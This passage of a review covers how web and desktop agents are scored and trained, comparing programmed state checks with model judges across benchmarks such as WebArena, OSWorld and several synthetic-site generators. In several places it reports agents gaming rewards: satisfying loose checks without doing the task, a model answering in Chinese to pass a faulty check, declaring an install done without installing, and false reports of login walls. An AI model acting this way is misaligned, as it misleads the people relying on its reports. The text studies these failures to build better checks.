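new     = orders in after that are not in before

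pass the run only if
    new contains exactly one order, and it is paid
    and the order lists exactly one product, in quantity 1
    and that product is in kettles
    and its price equals lowest
    and nothing else differs between before and after, except
        one new payment record and a kettle stock lower by 1
otherwise fail the run
```

The check compares the purchase with every blue kettle in the shop, including those the agent never saw. A judge that reads only the recording can't do this. The last condition catches an added newsletter subscription or a changed delivery address. It has two exceptions because every correct purchase also changes the stock and payment records.

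Someone still has to interpret the request. This version ignores delivery costs and accepts either kettle if two share the lowest price. It also checks only the final state, so an agent that deleted a saved address and then typed it in again could pass. When the task is to find information, the database shouldn't change, and the program compares the agent's answer with a stored one.

### Copies built by hand

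*WebArena* (2023) uses copied websites, which avoid the CAPTCHAs and unannounced changes of live ones. The copies run on open-source shop, forum and software-development programs and contain data from real sites.

The REAL benchmark (2025) imitates products including Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 11 copied sites and 112 everyday tasks. Code checks tasks that change a site by comparing its state before and after, and a model judges the answers to information requests.

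In *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues (2025) used REAL's judge for all 112 tasks because they considered it more accurate than REAL's hard-coded check, which reads the browser's storage.

### How often programmed checks are wrong

Lù and colleagues had experts label a set of runs, on which the official checks had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. In 100 runs with 27 successes, checks with these rates would pass 15 of the successes and 3 of the 73 failures. The GPT-4o judge would pass 22 of the successes and 10 of the failures.

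Recall minus false positive rate is therefore about 0.52 for the checks and 0.70 for the judge. If the errors were random, then under Rad and colleagues' formula the checks and the judge would be about equally good for training on tasks the agent solves 10% of the time, and the judge would be better on easier tasks.

A check always gives the same final state the same verdict, so its errors are not random. This can help the agent. If a check rejects full sentences, as WebArena's check for the national park in Maine does, the agent can learn to reply with the name alone, much as Egashira and colleagues' model got around a faulty check by answering in Chinese. But consistency does harm when a check is too loose, because an agent may find a way to satisfy it without doing the task and earn the reward every time.

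The checks varied widely in quality. According to figures from Xue and colleagues, the checks for the basic ServiceNow tasks had 100% precision and 91.9% recall, but recall was 53.8% on WebArena and 38.5% on the harder ServiceNow tasks.

Faulty checks also make agents look less capable than they are. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 WebArena tasks that agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed. About 134 of them had a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous request or a faulty check. That is a fifth of the 684 tasks the agents had attempted.

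WebArena's checks can also be too lenient. For 176 tasks, the check only looks for certain text somewhere in the answer, so a wrong answer that contains the text can pass. *Surfer 2* (2025) added model judges to catch such cases and corrected the labels of 71 tasks. The desktop benchmark OSWorld had similar problems, and XLANG, the group that maintains it, fixed more than 300 issues in its tasks and checks to produce OSWorld-Verified.

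### What WebArena-Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (2025) describes an audit of all 812 WebArena tasks. The auditors corrected checks that did not match their tasks, clarified ambiguous requests, and replaced text searches with comparisons that allow for different ways of writing the same value. For tasks that change something, the new checks verify the change on the server by examining the requests that the browser sent to the site, according to ServiceNow's documentation.

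The agent must now also answer in a fixed format, stating what kind of action it took and whether it succeeded. This corrects a type of false success. Under the old checks, an agent that ran out of steps could pass if it happened to be on the right page, even though it had not recognized that it was finished. An agent that looked for a fact and failed to find it could pass a navigation task in the same way.

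One old request asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. Agents formatted the addresses differently, so the new version specifies the name, state and zip code. The number of airports also differed in the documentation's example, where the agent's quoted reply names one and the structured answer next to it lists two.

For the one agent tested, the repairs reduced wrong rejections by about 11%. The auditors also selected 137 difficult tasks as a cheaper test.

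### Websites and checks written by models

People can repair 812 checks by hand, but training takes thousands more. In 2026, several teams had models write the tasks and checks, and in most cases the websites too.

*InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 a short description of a website and a screenshot of a real one as a style guide. The model first creates tasks, then designs the data and functions those tasks need, and finally builds the pages. Only the functions the tasks use have to work. The checks give partial credit. For a newsletter subscription, for example, an agent earns 0.35 for submitting a valid email address with the right option selected, 0.30 if the site stores a matching record, and 0.35 for the final confirmation.

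Partial credit makes more tasks useful for group-relative training. When an agent attempted each of 4,000 tasks four times, its four scores differed on 767 tasks with partial credit, compared with 174 when the checks only passed or failed each run.

In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) imitate mini-apps, the small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. An agent first attempts a task in the real mini-app. A coding model then uses the screenshots from that attempt to write a small web app for that one task, with a programmed check built in. Failed attempts can be used too, because their screenshots still show what the pages look like.

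Partial credit can reward an agent that has made no progress. Cao and colleagues illustrate their checks with an order for a beef burger without onions. Half the reward is for having a burger in the cart and half is for having no onions. By that formula, an agent that leaves the cart empty earns half the reward, because an empty cart has no onions.

A model that both builds an example of the finished task and writes the check may test only for its own construction steps. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the two jobs. One agent prepares the starting and finished states. A second agent, which sees the request and both states but not how the first produced them, writes a check that has to tell the states apart.

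*SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses real desktop programs in containers, which can be reset like a copied website. One model proposes a task and its check, another reviews the wording and logic, and a third tries the task in the container. After a first round of training, the system creates easier tasks by splitting those the agent failed and harder tasks by combining those it solved.

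Awadallah and colleagues rely more on people. They record people using a real site, have a coding agent write a copy, and review the copy over three to five rounds. For tasks that change the site's data, a program lists every database row that differs after the run, and a model judge decides whether the changes are exactly the ones the user asked for. The verdict still comes from a model, but it is based on exact records instead of screenshots.

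| System | Where the agent practices | Scale | Success before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteWeb (January 2026) | Invented websites | 600 training tasks | UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld-Verified: 24.5% → 31.4% |
| GUI-Genesis (February 2026) | One small web app per task | 969 training tasks | Qwen2.5-VL-32B on real mini-apps: 36.9% → 42.3% |
| CUA-Gym (May 2026) | 94 imitation web apps, 16 desktop programs | 32,112 tasks, 10,858 of them used in training | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on OSWorld-Verified: 62.2% → 72.6% |
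| Fara-1.5 (June 2026) | Six synthetic sites, plus live sites | Synthetic sites supply 12.8% of the training data | No separate figure for the synthetic sites |
| ScaleCUA (July 2026) | Desktop programs in containers | About 24,000 tasks, nearly 3,000 of them selected for training | Qwen3.5-9B on OSWorld: 41.8% → 68.7% |

Fara-1.5-9B scored 63.4% on the live tasks of Online-Mind2Web, compared with 34.1% for its predecessor. But Awadallah and colleagues also changed the base model, the agent that produces the training runs and the judges, so this comparison can't show how much the synthetic sites contributed.

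### How well the generated checks work

In InfiniteWeb, 1.5% of websites still failed automated tests of their functions after up to eight rounds of repairs. People then reviewed 100 tasks for whether the request was clear and the check correct, and accepted 95. In GUI-Genesis, a script performs the ideal run and confirms that it earns the reward. About 83% of the apps passed within five attempts. Cao and colleagues still used the apps that failed in training, to keep the tasks the same as in their comparison on real apps.

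These tests mainly show that a correct run can pass, and show less about failed runs, especially near misses. CUA-Gym requires each check to reject the starting state, which is easy because the agent hasn't done anything yet. A check for the blue kettle could meet this requirement and still accept the second-cheapest one. Wang and colleagues therefore also have several models vote on how easily an agent could exploit each check, and have a stronger agent attempt the task.

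Only Lv and colleagues had people label a sample of finished runs, 160 in total.

| Programs | Successful runs rejected | Failed runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's everyday programs | 13 of 82 | 9 of 18 |
| ScienceBoard's scientific programs | 4 of 35 | 2 of 25 |
| All | 17 of 117 (15%) | 11 of 43 (26%) |

*Calculated from the published percentages and error counts.*

A check that passes a quarter of failed runs is no better than the median model judge in OSReward, which passed about 21%, though on different runs. The sample is small, and the rate for the everyday programs is based on 18 failures. Still, a generated check can often be wrong even if it gives the same verdict every time.

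Yet the agent trained on these checks gained 27 points on OSWorld, which has its own checks. In the sample, the training checks' recall minus their false positive rate was still about 0.6, and their errors may have been too scattered across tasks for the agent to learn one shortcut that worked on most of them.

### What copies leave out

These collections include far fewer sites than the live web. GUI-Genesis produced 1,118 small single-task apps, and CUA-Gym has 94 web apps that each support many tasks. WebGym, by contrast, uses more than 127,000 websites. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lack logins, rate limits, network delays and rare server failures. An agent trained only on such copies never encounters a CAPTCHA, so it can't learn when to report one.

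Developers can add some of these difficulties back. In CUA-Gym, the same mail site can start with an empty inbox, an approaching project deadline or a large backlog, and a shop's stock could vary in the same way. Kara and colleagues simulated common website failures on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager, and agents succeeded much less often when these occurred. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on runs in which an agent recovered from such failures, which raised the model's recovery rate by 89% in relative terms.

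WorkArena, the basic ServiceNow test, instead runs on the real platform and checks the platform's internal state. However, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that the platform runs on remote servers and can't be reset to an exact state.

Copies can also be simpler to navigate. *ShopGym* (2026) compared three synthetic shops with seven real ones. The pages were about equally complex and the shops had similar numbers of distinct screens, but each screen in the synthetic shops had fewer links to others. The developers had deliberately left out marketing pages and external links, where an agent can get lost on a real site.

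Generated sites also tend to resemble each other, because models repeat the same styles and kinds of task. InfiniteWeb uses screenshots to counter this. In CUA-Gym, spreading the same number of example runs over 80 environments instead of 10 improved the trained agent modestly, and doubling the number of runs across the 80 helped considerably more. This experiment does not support the view of Awadallah and colleagues that diversity matters more than volume.

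The quality of the sites matters too. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, build websites for the same number of tasks as InfiniteWeb. Claude Code's sites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6 for InfiniteWeb's. Training on Claude Code's sites raised success on Online-Mind2Web by 0.7 points, while training on InfiniteWeb's raised it by 5.7 points.

### Transfer to live websites and apps

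InfiniteWeb provides direct evidence that skills learned on synthetic sites carry over to live ones. After training on them, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 23.0% to 28.7%, a gain of about 17 of the 300 tasks.

Some of the improvement may come from better habits. Zhang and colleagues looked at desktop tasks that the untrained agent always failed and the trained one always completed. When asked to install Spotify, the untrained agent found it in the software store and declared the task done without clicking "Install", while the trained agent completed the installation. A lenient judge might have rewarded the first run, but a check of the installed programs would not have. The researchers chose these examples because the improvement was clear, so the examples don't show how common it was.

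OpenWebRL's agent gained more, about 16 points, from training on live sites with a model judge. But OpenWebRL used a different model and far more tasks, so the two results can't show which method is better.

GUI-Genesis offers a fairer comparison, though it uses mini-apps instead of websites. Cao and colleagues trained the same agent in three ways and had people judge its runs on 149 tasks in the real mini-apps. They also tested each version of the agent on copies made for the same tasks, where both the code and a model judge scored it.

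| Training | Real apps: successes, by people | Copies: successes, by code | Copies: successes, by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 55 | 58 | 95 |
| Real apps, model judge | 61 | 66 | 95 |
| Copies, model judge | 62 | 71 | 104 |
| Copies, programmed checks | 63 | 73 | 107 |

*Numbers of tasks out of 149, calculated from the published percentages.*

A cautious reading of the results is that training on copies worked about as well as training on the real apps. Cao and colleagues conclude that copies worked better, but the difference was two tasks, well within chance. The source of the reward also made little difference. Among agents trained on copies, the scores of those rewarded by a judge and those rewarded by code differed by one task.

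The judge nevertheless reported far more successes than the code did, 107 against 73 for the last agent. In one ride-booking task, the judge missed that the agent had chosen the wrong intermediate stops. Some of the other disagreements may come from faults in the code.

The savings from training on copied apps are clearer than the difference in the agents' skill. Cao and colleagues estimate that 12,000 runs on the real apps would cost over $28,000, while generating all the copies, including those for testing, cost $302. Renting phones in the cloud accounts for nearly all of the $28,000, and the judge for only about $60. Training on live websites needs no rented phones, so copying websites would save less.

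### Combining checks and judges

Developers can combine programmed checks with model judges. REAL uses code to check tasks that change something and a judge for free-text answers. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests whether agents can handle websites in the designs of different eras. It has programmed checks for 229 of its 231 goals and uses a GPT-5.1 judge for subjective cases. The checks and the judge agreed on 99.87% of the runs collected from a stronger agent for training. If most of those runs succeeded, this figure is weak evidence of how often the judge passes failures.

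Awadallah and colleagues use a synthetic site whenever a task can be set up on one, because they find verdicts based on the site's database more reliable. They use the Universal Verifier for all other tasks.

Mixing in reliable checks can also limit the damage a faulty reward does in training, as it did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. But those experiments used the same kind of task throughout. A web agent might learn to finish its tasks on copied sites and still stop early on live ones, where only the judge scores the run.

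Copies also let a developer test a judge before using it on live sites. The judge grades thousands of runs on the copies, and the code shows which verdicts were wrong. Cao and colleagues compared the judge with the code on 2,000 runs, half of which the judge had passed. The code gave more than three-quarters of the passed runs a score above 0.8, where 1 means that every condition was met. A developer could use the disagreements to find errors in both the judge and the code, then revise the judge's prompt or pass mark.

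An error rate measured this way applies only to the kinds of failure that occur on the copies. It would not measure how often the judge accepts an agent's false report of a login wall, or an answer the agent gives from memory after encountering a CAPTCHA. People still have to label runs from live sites to measure that.
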